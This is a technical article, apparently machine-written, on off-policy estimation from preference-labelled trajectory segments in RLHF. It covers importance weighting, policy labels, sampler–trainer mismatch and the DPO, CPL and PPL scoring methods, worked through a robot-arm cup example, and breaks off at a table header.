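# Off-policy estimation from preference-labelled trajectory segments in reinforcement learning from human feedback

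## What a labelled segment contains and what has to be estimated from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a formula for it. Usually, annotators pick the better of two samples of behaviour, and a training algorithm uses many such choices to change how the system acts. The early applications were simulated robots and video games, and the release of ChatGPT made the method widely known. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one part of post-training for language models, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

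Annotators usually compare samples from an earlier version of the system than the one in training, but developers want to know how good the new version's behaviour is. How much they can learn about it from the old judgements depends on exactly what each judgement records.

### States, actions and the objective

As an example, a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf in two steps. It grips the cup by the handle or the rim, then lifts it slowly or fast. The state is the situation when the arm acts (cup on the table, held by the handle, or held by the rim), and the action is what the arm does. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout of a policy is the sequence of states and actions that results when the arm draws every action from that policy until the task is over. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each action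 under the policy, and each transition, meaning the environment's response to an action.

Let the reward be 1 if the cup ends up on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards. Longer tasks usually discount it, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1. The objective is the expected return:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with rollouts drawn from π

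With γ = 1, J(π) in the cup task is the chance that the cup reaches the shelf. Suppose the arm first runs under a policy μ that uses the two grips equally often and lifts fast four times out of five. Training then produces a policy π that grips the handle four times out of five and lifts slowly nine times out of ten.

| Grip | Lift | Chance of success | Probability under μ | Probability under π |
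|---|---|---|---|---|
| handle | slow | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| handle | fast | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| rim | slow | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| rim | fast | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Multiplying and adding gives J(μ) = 0.43 and J(π) = 0.782.

The same expectation can be taken from any point in the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the value V(s) of a policy as the expected return from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the first action is a and the policy chooses the later ones, and the advantage is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s). Under μ, gripping the rim has a Q of 0.52 and gripping the handle 0.34, so the rim has an advantage of +0.09. Under π, the Q-values are 0.59 for the rim and 0.83 for the handle, and the rim's advantage is −0.192. The physics of the cup is the same in both cases, but the better grip changes because the two policies lift the cup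 differently afterwards.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two policies are. In a given state, the KL divergence of π from μ is the average of log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) over actions drawn from π. Using natural logarithms, it is 0.19 for the grip and 1.15 for the lift. It is not symmetric, and the divergence of μ from π is 1.36 for the lift. In language-model training, the objective usually includes a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, typically the model before RLHF. A large β keeps the new policy close to the reference policy.

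### How annotators came to compare segments

Comparing short clips of behaviour predates RLHF for language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to deep reinforcement learning, and its set-up is still the template. The paper defines a trajectory segment as a sequence of consecutive observations and actions. Annotators watched two segments as one- to two-second video clips and could prefer one, call them equally good or decline to compare them. They typically took three to five seconds to answer.

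The current policy acted in the environment and learned from a predicted reward while annotators compared pairs of segments from its rollouts. At the same time, a neural network fitted the predicted reward to all comparisons so far. With 700 human labels per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 labels, were more mixed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

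The two segments in a pair generally began in different states, because the experimenters did not assume that they could reset the environment at will. The algorithm drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent for labelling those on which several reward predictors' outputs differed most, so the labelled pairs were not a random sample of behaviour. Each database entry contained the first segment, the second segment and the label, but not the policy that produced each segment.

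### From a comparison to a probability

To learn from such triples one needs a rule that connects labels with something numerical. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. Give each segment a score S. The probability that an annotator prefers segment 1 is then

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = σ(S₁ − S₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

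Christiano and colleagues scored each segment by summing its predicted rewards. Other scores, such as those based on regret or on the optimal advantage, lead to different conclusions from the same labels.

Training fits the scores by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the total loss over the dataset. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(margin), where the margin is the preferred segment's score minus the other segment's score. Suppose one segment shows the cup reaching the shelf (score 1) and the other shows it falling (score 0). The model then predicts that annotators choose the success 73 per cent of the time. A label favouring the success adds 0.31 to the loss, and a label favouring the fall adds 1.31. If the scores were equal, either label would add 0.69.

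### What the label leaves out

A label records which segment the annotator preferred, but not by how much. If annotators choose the success over the failure 90 per cent of the time, the fitted gap between the two is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, since people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Under that assumption, the same 90 per cent implies a gap of about 2.8. The improvement from μ to π, 0.352 in units of success probability, becomes 0.77 in the first fit and 1.00 in the second. The scale of an estimated J therefore depends on how annotators' errors are modelled.

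The labels also don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the predicted preference between two segments of equal length, which is why Christiano and colleagues normalised their predicted rewards to a mean of zero. The constant doesn't affect the choice between policies as long as all rollouts have the same length. If the arm could also give up after one step, adding 0.2 per step would add 0.4 to a full attempt and only 0.2 to giving up. This would shift the comparison between the two without any basis in the annotators' labels.

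A segment's outcome also depends partly on luck. A fast lift from the handle succeeds one time in five and a slow one nine times in ten, but an annotator who sees the fast lift succeed and the slow one fail will reasonably prefer the fast lift. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) stress this point in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* for control tasks, where a poor policy sometimes reaches a good state by chance. Luck averages out over enough comparisons from one known policy, but it is hard to tell from skill when the segments come from a mixture of unknown policies.

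It is harder to account for what happens after the clip ends. If the clip stops once the arm has gripped the cup, no reward has arrived yet, so a score that sums rewards is zero for both grips and the predicted preference is 50:50. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form of the example: when reward comes only at the goal, a segment that moves towards the goal and one that moves away from it have the same sum. People do not judge them as equal. According to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), annotators imagine how an unfinished segment continues, and their preference can reverse with the continuation they imagine. In the cup task, an annotator who expects the usual fast lift should prefer the rim (0.5 against 0.2), one who expects a slow lift should prefer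 the handle (0.9 against 0.6), and each is right about the lift they expect. A reward model fitted only to the first annotator's labels will steer training towards the rim, where the best the arm can achieve is 0.6.

The label does not show which continuation the annotator had in mind, and the record usually omits the policy that generated the segment. If the dataset contains both "rim over handle" and "handle over rim", the disagreement may come from annotator error, chance in the environment or two different policies. Cho and colleagues call it likelihood mismatch when a learning method attributes a difference between policies to chance.

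### Why the problem is off-policy from the first update

Estimating J(π) would be easy if one could run π and have people score every rollout. That is on-policy estimation, in which the data come from the policy under study, whereas off-policy estimation uses data from another policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) follows standard usage in calling the policy being learned the target policy and the one that produced the data the behaviour policy (here, the generating policy). Off-policy methods can reuse data from any source, including human demonstrators, but learning is more complicated and often less stable.

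RLHF may well begin on-policy. The arm runs under μ and annotators compare the segments, so at first the labels concern the current policy. The first update changes the policy, but the stored segments still come from μ. About 10 of 100 rollouts under μ show a slow lift by the handle, compared with 72 under π. Averaging the stored returns gives 0.43, which estimates the value of μ, not π.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all labels at the start of training instead of throughout, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. They attribute this to the distribution of visited states changing as the policy improves, so that a reward fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. Annotator error cannot explain the result, because in that experiment a program computed the labels from the true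 game score. The obvious remedy is to collect new labels during training, but this is expensive.

### Three routes from labels to J(π)

The most common approach is to fit a reward model and then optimise the policy against it. The logistic loss above yields a reward model r̂, and J(π) is estimated as the average of r̂ over new rollouts of π. The actions are then on-policy, but r̂ is still fitted to old segments, so the off-policy problem moves into the reward model, where it is harder to see. If new rollouts are not possible, more is required of the existing data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies learning from a fixed set of rollouts with a single numerical label for each. It proves that coming within ε of the best policy can take on the order of H⁴/ε² rollouts, where H is the number of steps, even if the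 data cover the relevant actions well and the environment is deterministic. Doubling the length of the task then multiplies the requirement by sixteen. The paper's guarantee for pairwise preferences has the same leading dependence on H, so comparisons can replace numerical labels without changing that dependence, up to constants that depend on the preference model.

The second route is to reweight the data. An importance weight is the probability of a sample under the target policy divided by its probability under the generating policy. George Washington University's *5.4 Off-Policy Monte Carlo* describes the basic method of weighting each observed return by this ratio. For the handle with a slow lift the weight is 0.72/0.10 = 7.2, and for the rim with a fast lift it is 0.02/0.40 = 0.05. The environment's probabilities appear in both numerator and denominator, so they cancel. Averaging the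 weighted returns of μ gives 0.782 in expectation, which is J(π), without any new rollouts. This method requires μ's action probabilities, which the triples of 2017 did not contain.

Comparisons provide no observed returns to weight, so the weights have to be applied elsewhere. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava and Jain, 2024) uses logged rankings to estimate how well another policy would agree with human feedback, without a new human study. Its target is a probability of agreement rather than a hidden reward, so its J differs from the one defined above. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) combines reweighting with the first route by putting the weights in the reward model's loss. The reward model then has to be fitted again after each policy update.

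On the third route there is no separate reward model, because the policy itself supplies the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it for language models, with a prompt x and a response y. They start from the KL-penalised objective, whose best policy has a known form:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is practically impossible to compute for a language model, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The resulting Bradley–Terry model contains only policies, and ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss trains π directly.

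The same labels move the policy further when the penalty, weighted by β, is weaker. In a toy case involving only the grip, the reference policy uses both grips equally often and annotators prefer the handle 80 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the fitted policy takes the handle with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. With β = 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.94.

Hejna and colleagues extended the idea to segments of several steps, using the sum of the policy's log-probabilities along the segment as the score. This amounts to scoring by optimal advantage and requires an assumption about the policy that generated the segments. The third route also provides the least information about J(π) along the way. It outputs a policy, and anyone who wants to know how good that policy is must estimate its value separately.

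### When the segment is a language-model response

A language model's generation of a response can be described in two ways. In the description Lambert presents as standard, the prompt is the state, the entire response is a single action, and the episode ends there, so there is no transition and nothing to discount. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) instead treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and all the text so far as the state. The transition is deterministic, since the new state is the old text with the token appended. The response has the same probability under both descriptions, but the token description also allows credit for a good response to be assigned to particular tokens. *From r to Q* shows that direct preference optimisation can be derived under the token description too.

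Pairs of language-model responses avoid much of what makes robot segments hard to interpret. Both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end, so the annotator doesn't have to imagine a continuation, and no environment adds randomness. The labels still don't set a zero point for the reward. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) note that labels determine the reward only up to an arbitrary function of the prompt. This function cancels when two policies are compared on the same prompts.

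The policy that generated a segment can be unknown. Direct preference optimisation ideally uses the model that generated the responses as its reference policy, but many public datasets come from models the user cannot access. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch with the original model.

The convenient picture also holds only for complete, single responses. A conversation has several turns, and the user's replies are transitions that no one controls. Long reasoning brings back the problem of unfinished segments, because developers often want labels for intermediate steps. Kim and colleagues point out that many pipelines produce these labels automatically, by having a model continue from the step several times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. The label therefore depends on which model continues from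 the step. In the example of the two grips, this procedure would score the rim higher if μ carried out the rest of the task and the handle higher if π did.

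## Recording which policy produced each segment

The importance weights in the cup example depend on the probability of every action under μ. Developers can easily save these probabilities while the arm acts, but often can't recover them afterwards. A policy label is a record stored with a segment that identifies the policy that produced it or lists that policy's action probabilities. The name of a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network's weights) is rarely enough, because other parts of the system also influence which action the arm takes.

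### What to store

Robots in training often take some random actions to discover better ones. Suppose π lifts slowly with probability 0.9 and fast otherwise, but on one lift in ten the controller ignores π and chooses the speed by coin flip. The arm then lifts slowly with probability 0.86 and fast with probability 0.14. Recording π's own probability of 0.10 for the fast lift would understate the actual probability by more than a quarter.

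In language models, the decoding settings have a similar effect. The temperature sharpens or flattens the network's probabilities before the program draws a token, and top-k and top-p sampling rule out unlikely tokens. vLLM, a widely used program for generating text, blocks banned words, then applies repetition penalties, temperature and top-k or top-p, in that order. By default it returns log-probabilities from before all these steps. An older version returned them from after the penalties and temperature, so the same field can mean different things in two logs. The "processed_logprobs" setting returns the values from after these steps. But when the program always takes the most likely token, that token's true probability is 1, and even this setting returns a lower one.

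In the cup task, a temperature of 0.5 squares μ's probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The arm now lifts fast 94 per cent of the time, but a log of the probabilities from before the temperature was applied still gives 80 per cent. Reweighting these rollouts towards π with the logged probabilities yields a success rate of 0.253 instead of 0.782. The error can be detected from the average weight, E[w], which is 0.10 × 7.2 + 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 1.8 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 1 with correct probabilities but 0.38 here. Dividing the estimate by 0.38 raises it only to 0.66. *Training inference mismatch*, a page in the documentation for the SWIFT training library, gives 1.0 as the ideal average weight. It also defines an effective sample size, 1/E[(w/E[w])²]. For μ and π this is 0.18, so 100 rollouts of μ count as about 18.

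A complete record contains:

- the checkpoint, noted for each action if it can change during a rollout
- the probability of each chosen action at the moment of sampling, and the software version that computed it
- the exploration noise and all decoding settings
- the starting state or prompt, and how the developers chose it
- the reason why the segment begins and ends where it does
- the rule that chose the pair, the probability with which it did so, and the number of candidates it rejected

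### When a segment counts as a rollout of π

Treating a segment as all or part of a rollout of π requires four assumptions. Each has a common violation that researchers can detect from a good log.

| Assumption | Common breach | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| The system drew each action from π with the recorded probability | Sampling and training software compute different probabilities | Average weight stays away from 1; recomputed values differ from stored ones |
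| π did not change within the segment | New network weights arrive halfway through a response | Several checkpoint numbers in one segment |
| Nobody picked the segment for its outcome | Developers keep only successes | Success rate near 100 per cent; gaps in the numbering of rollouts |
| The starting state comes from a known distribution | Clips begin in the middle of a rollout | Starting states differ between datasets or drift over time |

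The policy now routinely changes partway through a response. Some responses take much longer than others, and processors sit idle if every update waits for the slowest. The training systems in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), *MOLT* (2026) and *Li²SAO* (2026) therefore load new weights during generation and continue from the text so far. If the robot arm gripped the cup under μ and lifted it under π, it would succeed 71 per cent of the time, which differs from the value of either policy.

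Keeping a record for each token solves most of this problem. The system in *Li²SAO* stores each token's log-probability during sampling, so the segment counts as a rollout of a known, composite policy. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) instead averages age over a response's tokens, so a response written half by version 10 and half by version 12 appears as old as one written entirely by version 11. Recording checkpoint numbers can also be insufficient. The system in *PipelineRL* (2025) keeps intermediate results that the old weights computed for the earlier text, so no single checkpoint would reproduce the probabilities of the later tokens. The resulting mixture still stayed closer to the current policy, as measured by KL divergence, than conventional training did. *Laminar* (2025) avoids the issue by finishing each response with the version that began it, which is typically fewer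 than three versions out of date by the end.

Starting states matter because an earlier policy may have produced them. Suppose π does the gripping, μ does the lifting, and the clips begin after the grip. The success rate is then 0.8 × 0.34 + 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.376, below the 0.43 that μ achieves from the start. Labelling these clips with μ is correct for every action in them, but their average success rate is not J(μ).

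### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and train the network with another. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order additions differently, so they compute different probabilities for the same token. Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens that one program gave a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced many of the large disagreements to small numerical differences that changed which sub-networks ran.

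Most disagreements between the sampler and the trainer are tiny, but they can ruin training on their own. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares runs that differ only in whether they use an ordinary sampler or one that matches the trainer bit for bit. With the ordinary sampler, a mixture-of-experts model's training reward rose to 0.574, then fell to 0.255 after step 280. The reward reached 0.753 with the matching sampler.

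The small errors multiply over a whole segment. If the trainer's probability is 0.1 per cent below the sampler's at every token, a 1,000-token response has a weight of 0.37. In *Advantage Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked such trajectory weights during training. They divided the current policy's probability for a whole response by the probability under the copy that vLLM was running. The mean weight deviated from 1, which they interpreted as a mismatch between the two policies.

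However, weights average 1 over enough samples even when the policies differ greatly, as μ and π do, provided that the stored probabilities are right and the sampler can produce everything the target policy can. A lasting deviation suggests that one of these conditions has failed or that the batches missed rare responses with huge weights. The latter is plausible for long responses because, as Do and colleagues note, weights usually shrink with length, so a few large ones have to make up the average. These researchers also refreshed the vLLM copy only periodically, so their weights reflect both numerical mismatch and ordinary delay.

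Many training programs don't store the sampler's probabilities and instead recompute them with the trainer. Li's *Rollout Correction*, part of the documentation for the training library verl, lists this as a common mistake, because the recomputed policy is not the one that generated the data. In the second experiment of *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, recomputing the probabilities caused the training reward to fall from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, and eventually to almost zero. The usual estimates of KL divergence stayed nearly flat over the first 700 steps, so a developer who watched only those would have missed the problem. Correct records are necessary for estimating J(π), but they don't make the sampler and trainer compute the same probabilities. Using the sampler's stored probabilities prevented the final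 collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4, because the trainer kept improving its own version of the network and not the one that generated the responses.

Correct weights can also be very noisy. Yu and colleagues show that the ratio for one token is p + (1 − p)e^ε, where p is the trainer's probability and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. With ε = 1, the ratio is 2.55 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, rare large values of ε made their error bound for exact reweighting more than twenty times as large as their bound for no correction. Many systems therefore cap the weights. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, gives a range of 0.2 to 5. The log should hold the uncapped values, since they can't be recovered from the capped ones.

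### Pairs chosen because they are informative

Annotators' time is expensive, so developers often pick the pairs from which they expect to learn most. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the most common uncertainty-based rule is to choose pairs on which reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did in their experiments. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that this rule can use labels on behaviour irrelevant to the best policy. They instead fit several value functions and choose the two segments whose difference in value the functions disagree about most. Ten comparisons were enough for good results on some simulated robot-arm tasks.

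Any such rule changes what the dataset contains. Suppose a developer picks the pairs with the largest gap in estimated regret, where regret is the best possible chance of success, 0.9, minus the segment's own chance. If the estimates are accurate, every pair contains a slow lift by the handle (regret 0) and a fast one (regret 0.7). Half of the stored segments then show the slow lift by the handle, which μ performs one time in ten, and none shows a lift by the rim. Their average success rate is 0.55 instead of 0.43. Comparing the stored pairs with the full set of rollouts reveals the change, but only if someone kept the full set or at least counted it.

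The fitted scores may still be valid. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the rule doesn't depend on the labels, annotators' choices on the selected pairs follow the same probabilities as before, and the fit only lacks information about lifts by the rim. But *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that when language models are the annotators, active selection can expose systematic errors that balance out over the ordinary distribution of comparisons. For example, a judge might overrate fast lifts by the handle and underrate fast lifts by the rim, and be right on average over μ's rollouts. Its scores on the selected pairs would then be too high, because those pairs include only the lifts it overrates.

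Random selection with known probabilities is much easier to correct for. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) draws pairs in proportion to m(1 − m), where m is the estimated probability that annotators prefer the first option. This product is 0.25 for an evenly balanced pair and 0.09 for a 90:10 pair, so the rule draws the balanced pair 2.8 times as often. Weighting each comparison by 1/(m(1 − m)) restores the original proportions if the log records the value of m used for each draw, since the estimate changes as labels arrive.

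If a rule always selects the highest-scoring pair, every other pair has no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for that. Adding some randomly chosen pairs would fix this, perhaps with little loss in performance. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests an uncertainty-based rule in direct preference optimisation, with fresh responses and equal labelling budgets, and finds it hard to improve on random choice.

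### Segments kept or cut because they succeeded

If developers keep only the successful rollouts from μ, about 43 of 100 remain, and 60 per cent of these use the rim. Inferring the policy from this dataset would suggest that μ favours the rim, although it uses both grips equally. Reweighting the remaining rollouts towards π gives an impossible success rate of 1.82. If the dataset records that 57 rollouts were removed, developers can correct the estimate by multiplying it by the fraction kept, which gives 1.82 × 0.43 = 0.782.

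Such filters are normal in language-model training. For programming tasks, Do and colleagues kept only the user-submitted solutions from coding websites that passed the tests and were shorter than 4,000 tokens. This makes sense for teaching a model to imitate good solutions, but the remaining solutions no longer represent what the programmers typically wrote.

Cutting is harder to spot than filtering. A system that ends every rollout at the moment of success leaves the policy label valid, because it applies the same rule to all rollouts and uses only what has already happened. An editor who keeps only the last two seconds before each success has to know the outcome first, so a fast lift by the handle always works in the clips, although four in five such lifts fail. Cutting can also change measured success rates, so the record should state why each segment ends where it does.

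### Four sources of segments

| Source | Actions match recorded probabilities | Policy fixed within segment | Not picked for outcome | Known starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts | Yes, with the sampler's own values | Yes, if updates wait for the segment to end | Yes, if every rollout enters the pool | Yes |
| Buffer of old checkpoints | Yes, if saved at sampling time | As for fresh rollouts | Yes, if the buffer discards by age and not by reward | Yes, if saved; the mix of tasks may have changed |
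| Human demonstrations | No | Doubtful, as people learn and tire | Seldom | Only if the developers set the tasks |
| Responses from outside models | Seldom | Usually, within one response | Only if the collector kept everything | Yes, for the developers' own prompts |

Old data can be reweighted in the same way as new data if the records are good. The buffer in *Motif 3* tags each response with the version of the weights that produced it and stores the log-probabilities from the time of sampling, so the trainer can reweight the response later. The reweighted data is less informative about π the further π has moved since sampling.

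Human demonstrations can't meet the first assumption, because nobody knows how likely a person was to act differently. Do and colleagues treat expert solutions as samples from the optimal policy and, for simplicity, set the probability of each to about 1. This is accurate only where there is a single good solution. Suppose demonstrators always lift slowly, and grip the handle four times out of five and the rim otherwise. The correct weight towards π is 0.9 for both grips (0.72/0.8 for the handle and 0.18/0.2 for the rim). Setting every probability to 1 changes the weights to 0.72 and 0.18, so a demonstration with the rim counts for a quarter as much as one with the handle.

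Outside models do assign probabilities to their outputs, but the provider may not release these or the decoding settings, and may replace the model without changing its name. Some segments also mix sources. In the programming data of Do and colleagues, a person wrote each solution and Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash added a step-by-step explanation, so neither the person's probabilities nor the model's would alone describe the whole segment. Learning methods that need a policy label can use such data only with a pseudo-label, which is an assumed generating policy.

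## Choosing the score that explains the labels

Whether a dataset needs policy labels depends on how annotators judge behaviour. If they only add up the rewards they see, it doesn't matter which policy generated the segment, but if they also judge where the behaviour is leading, it matters which policy they expect to continue after the segment ends. Developers assume one or the other when they choose the score S for the Bradley–Terry model. The most common scores are all sums over the steps of a segment. In the table, Q\* and V\* are values under optimal behaviour and π\* is the optimal policy.

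| Score | Each step contributes | Who continues after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) | Nobody; only the segment counts |
| Summed optimal advantage | γᵗ (Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ)) | The optimal policy, whoever generated the segment |
| Log-ratio to a reference policy | β log(π\*/π_ref) for the chosen action | The best policy under a KL penalty |
| Negative regret | Q^π(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ) | The generating policy π |

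These scores can rank the same two grips differently. Two clips from μ that stop once the arm holds the cup, one by the handle and one by the rim, have the same summed reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for the handle and −0.3 for the rim, because it is calculated for a slow lift, which succeeds with probability 0.9 from the handle and 0.6 from the rim. Under this score, annotators should choose the handle 57 per cent of the time. With μ's usual lifts, the chances of success are 0.34 from the handle and 0.52 from the rim. Negative regret is then −0.56 for the handle and −0.38 for the rim, so annotators should choose the rim 54 per cent of the time.

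### Summed reward or optimal advantage

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue against summed reward with an example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, and the other avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape lowers the reward, so the sum favours the car that is about to crash. They propose using the optimal advantage instead and call its negative "regret", although this quantity doesn't account for the policy that generated the segment.

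In a deterministic environment without discounting, the optimal advantage of a step is r + V\*(next state) − V\*(current state). Over a segment the values in the middle cancel, which leaves

summed reward + V\*(last state) − V\*(first state)

The score is the reward collected plus the improvement in the agent's prospects. When the environment involves chance, the two formulas can give different scores. If a fast lift by the handle succeeds, the simplified formula gives the whole segment 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1, and if a slow lift by the handle fails, it gives −0.9. The optimal advantages are −0.7 for the fast lift and 0 for the slow lift whatever the outcome, because they depend on the decision.

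This difference affects what can be learned even from perfect labels. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a gamble gives w or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking only if w is above 10. Annotators who rank outcomes without error will put the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, whether w is 9 or 11, so no number of their labels would show which action is right. Annotators who compare decisions would change their answer at w = 10. Knox and colleagues prove that, in general, labels that follow the optimal advantage determine the set of optimal policies, provided that annotators compare every possible pair of segments infinitely often. With summed reward, noisy labels help because the frequency of each preference depends on how much the segments' rewards differ. But these labels still don't determine the constant per step, and for segments of one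 step they contain no information about the discount factor.

### From optimal advantage to log-probabilities

The optimal advantage is awkward to fit directly, because every candidate reward has its own Q\* and V\*. Hejna and colleagues get round this with maximum-entropy control, which adds a bonus for unpredictable actions to the objective:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − α log π(aₜ|sₜ)) ]

The weight α sets the size of the bonus. In a state s, the best policy chooses probabilities p(a) that sum to one and maximise

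Σₐ p(a) [Q\*(s, a) − α log p(a)]

At the maximum, the expression in square brackets must be the same for every action, or shifting a little probability between two actions would raise the total. (Differentiating also produces a constant −α, but it is the same for every action.) An average of identical numbers is that number, so the bracket equals the maximum itself, which is V\*(s). Rearranging gives

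α log π\*(a|s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage. With α = 0.5 and the cup held by the handle, the optimal policy lifts slowly with probability 0.80, and V\* is 1.01. The advantages are −0.11 for the slow lift and −0.81 for the fast one. Even the best action now has a negative advantage because V\* includes the entropy bonus, but the gap between the two lifts is still 0.7.

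Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for contrastive preference learning (CPL), the method of Hejna and colleagues:

−log σ( α Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) − α Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻) )

The plus sign marks the preferred segment. With unlimited labels that follow this score, π converges to the optimal policy for the annotators' reward. The score cannot include an arbitrary constant, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one.

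With limited data, many policies reach the same loss, including some that put high probability on actions nobody has compared. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the less preferred segment a smaller weight in the loss. *PAWS* (2026) fits a separate advantage function to segments from an unknown distribution, then uses it to weight whole segments when updating the policy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) follows from the same steps if a KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus. The bracket becomes Q\*(s, a) − β log(p(a)/π_ref(a|s)), so the optimal advantage is β log(π\*/π_ref). The episode ends after a complete response y to a prompt x, so Q\* is the reward r(x, y). V\*(x) is then β log Z(x), which cancels between two responses to the same prompt.

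The reference policy can change which response ranks higher. Suppose the trained model gives response A a probability of 0.2 and response B a probability of 0.4, while the reference model gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The scaled log-ratio is 0.69β for A and −0.69β for B, so A scores higher although it is less likely under the trained model. CPL's score would rank B first. Neither formula has a term for the policy that generated the responses. The reference model may well have generated them, but it appears in the formula only as the baseline from which the penalty measures change.

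### Adding the generating policy

Hejna and colleagues treat negative regret and optimal advantage as the same thing. Cho and colleagues separate them: their method, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), replaces Q\* with Q^π, the value when the generating policy carries on. To express this score through policies alone, they work out what π loses in later states. In any one state, following π instead of π\* costs V\* minus the average of Q\* − α log π. Since V\* − Q\* = −α log π\*, this cost is α times the KL divergence of π from π\*. Adding up the cost over the states that π would visit later gives

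Q^π(s, a) − V\*(s) = α [ log π\*(a|s) − D(π, π\*; s, a) ]

where D is the expected discounted sum of those divergences after the action a. With α = 0.5, lifting the cup as μ does after gripping the handle has a divergence of 0.84 and so costs 0.42.

D depends on the generating policy's action probabilities, so the method needs policy labels. During training, the method estimates D from the segment itself. If D is zero everywhere, the score is the same as CPL's, so CPL in effect treats every segment as if the optimal policy had generated it. Cho and colleagues also recover DPO from their approximate loss by assuming that the reference policy generated both segments. Kim and colleagues apply negative regret to language models, where the generating policy is the one that continues the text towards a point at which someone could plausibly verify the answer.

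The main argument for this score is likelihood mismatch, which Cho and colleagues illustrate with two policies and two states. The poor policy π earns +10 after reaching s₂, more than it earns from s₁. The optimal policy π\* earns +20 after reaching s₁, more than it earns from s₂. Labels that reflect these results favour s₂ in π's segments and s₁ in π\*'s segments. These preferences are consistent once each segment is labelled with the policy that produced it, because s₁ is the better state but π acts poorly after reaching it.

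Without policy labels, a learner that attributes every segment to π\* sees the same policy do better from s₂ in some pairs and from s₁ in others. It can only explain this as chance in the environment. If three quarters of the pairs come from π and the annotators make few errors, about 75 per cent of the labels favour s₂. The fit then scores s₂ higher than s₁ by about log 3, or 1.1. More labels from the same mixture would reduce the variance of this estimate but would not correct it.

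### Why a late mistake counts twice

A two-step task shows a side effect of negative regret. A good action gives a reward of 1 and a bad action gives 0. With no discounting or entropy bonus, V\* is 2 at the first step and 1 at the second. One segment has a good action followed by a bad one, and the other has the reverse. The policy that generated each segment always takes that segment's actions in the same order.

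| Segment | Return | Optimal advantage | Negative regret, step 1 | Negative regret, step 2 | Sum of negative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
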